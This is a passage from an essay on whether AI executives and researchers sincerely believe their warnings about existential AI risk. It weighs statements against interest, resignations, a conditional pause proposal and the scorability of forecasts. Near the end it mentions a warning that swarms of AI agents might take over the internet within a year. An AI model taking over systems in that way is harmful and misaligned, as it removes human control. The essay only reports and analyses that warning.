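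These critics disagree about what the companies are hiding. Sacks thinks Anthropic does want regulation, but for selfish reasons, while Stop AI thinks the laboratories don't really want to slow down. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, had a different complaint, which doesn't require anyone to be insincere. She argued that the real danger is already here, in lost jobs, more surveillance and concentrated power, and that the companies keep talking about distant threats instead.

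The dispute intensified in September, in the days before the *Narativ* panel. ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, like Amodei, called for a slowdown, saying AI development "should be slower than it otherwise could be". It also reports that two former Anthropic safety researchers said existential threats were getting too little attention.

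The newsletter Big Technology rejected the idea that such warnings are marketing. Politicians were already using them to call for hearings and pauses, which could hold up new data centres, reduce revenue and hurt both companies' plans to sell shares. The newsletter argued that if this was marketing, it was "a massive failure". It also said that many people in Silicon Valley earnestly believe that AI could harm humanity.

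The harm a company suffers from its own warnings about AI is relevant to whether it was sincere, but doesn't prove what it intended. The company could have hoped the warnings would make its product sound powerful or lead to rules that suited it, and then got hearings instead. Its sincerity has to be judged by what it could have expected when it gave the warnings.

### When a statement against interest is evidence

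People generally find a damaging admission more believable than a boast, because someone who didn't believe it would have little reason to make it. The same reasoning applies to warnings about AI, as long as the warning actually goes against the speaker's interest.

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that an executive believes AI could kill everyone. If warning the public would clearly cost her money, she might do it 40% of the time if she believes it and 5% of the time if she doesn't. After hearing the warning, you should be about 89% sure that she believes it. But if a warning might also attract investors or keep out competitors, she might give it 60% of the time if she believes it and 40% if she doesn't. The same warning should then raise your confidence only to 60%. (All of these percentages are invented.)

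In 2026, nobody outside the AI companies can be sure whether they believe their own warnings. A proposal that commits a company to nothing unless others act is particularly weak evidence that it does. In June, Anthropic proposed a temporary halt to frontier development, but only if no competitor used the pause to get ahead. Daily Sabah notes that most observers thought this condition was nearly impossible to meet soon. A company that didn't believe in the danger could therefore have made the same offer at little risk, while one that did might also have insisted on the condition, since stopping alone could hand the lead to a less careful rival. The offer therefore does little to show which kind of company made it. Stopping profitable work without waiting for anyone else would be better evidence, because it costs a company much more.

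Employees have different interests from their companies. A researcher who resigns to speak out gives up a salary and any unvested shares. Someone who didn't believe their own warning would be less likely to do that. Big Technology points out that resigning can also bring rewards, such as podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with groups that lobby against AI. These could matter to some people, but unlike the lost pay, they are uncertain. Resigning still looks like fairly good evidence that someone believes the warning, especially if they had a lot to lose and no new job waiting.

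Reassurance should also be weighed against the speaker's incentives. An executive would probably say that her company's product is safe whether or not she believed it, so listeners learn little about what she thinks. They would learn more if a safety researcher whose funding depends on the danger said that it was smaller than he had thought.

### Sincere people can be wrong

Even perfect evidence that debaters are sincere wouldn't show who is right about AI risk. There is no particular reason to doubt that participants in the adversarial collaboration meant what they said, yet after eight weeks of sharing evidence, one group's median risk estimate was more than 150 times the other's. At least one group must have weighed that evidence badly.

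People can also come to believe what suits them. Debaters in the self-persuasion experiments moved towards the sides they had been randomly assigned, and an employee who spends years defending a company's product, or raising money to prevent a disaster, has much longer to be persuaded. Even if that person resigns, gives up the shares and is completely sincere, the belief may have had little to do with the evidence. Several people who resign from the same laboratory aren't independent witnesses either, because they have been exposed to each other's views, like chatbots that read each other's answers.

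Even if Sacks is right that Anthropic wants regulation in order to hurt its competitors, its warnings about AI could still be true. This is a practical reason to follow Zack Davis's advice to treat motives as off-topic by default and look at the claims themselves. Big Technology argues that this isn't possible yet, because the risk of AI killing everyone is "completely unquantifiable" and a percentage only makes a guess look mathematical. It is right that people can be confident without knowing, and the tournament's participants had no way to test their forecasts for 2100. But a warning about the next few years can be specific enough to test.

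Amodei's warning in September came close to being a forecast that could be scored. He said that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year, unless companies devoted more time to safeguards. The deadline is short enough for everyone to see what happens. But he gave no probability, "might be able to" could be true even if no agents try, and if nothing happens, people can argue that the safeguards worked. To make the warning scorable, he would have to say how likely such a takeover is by September 2027 with and without the safeguards he wants, and define in advance what would count as adding them.
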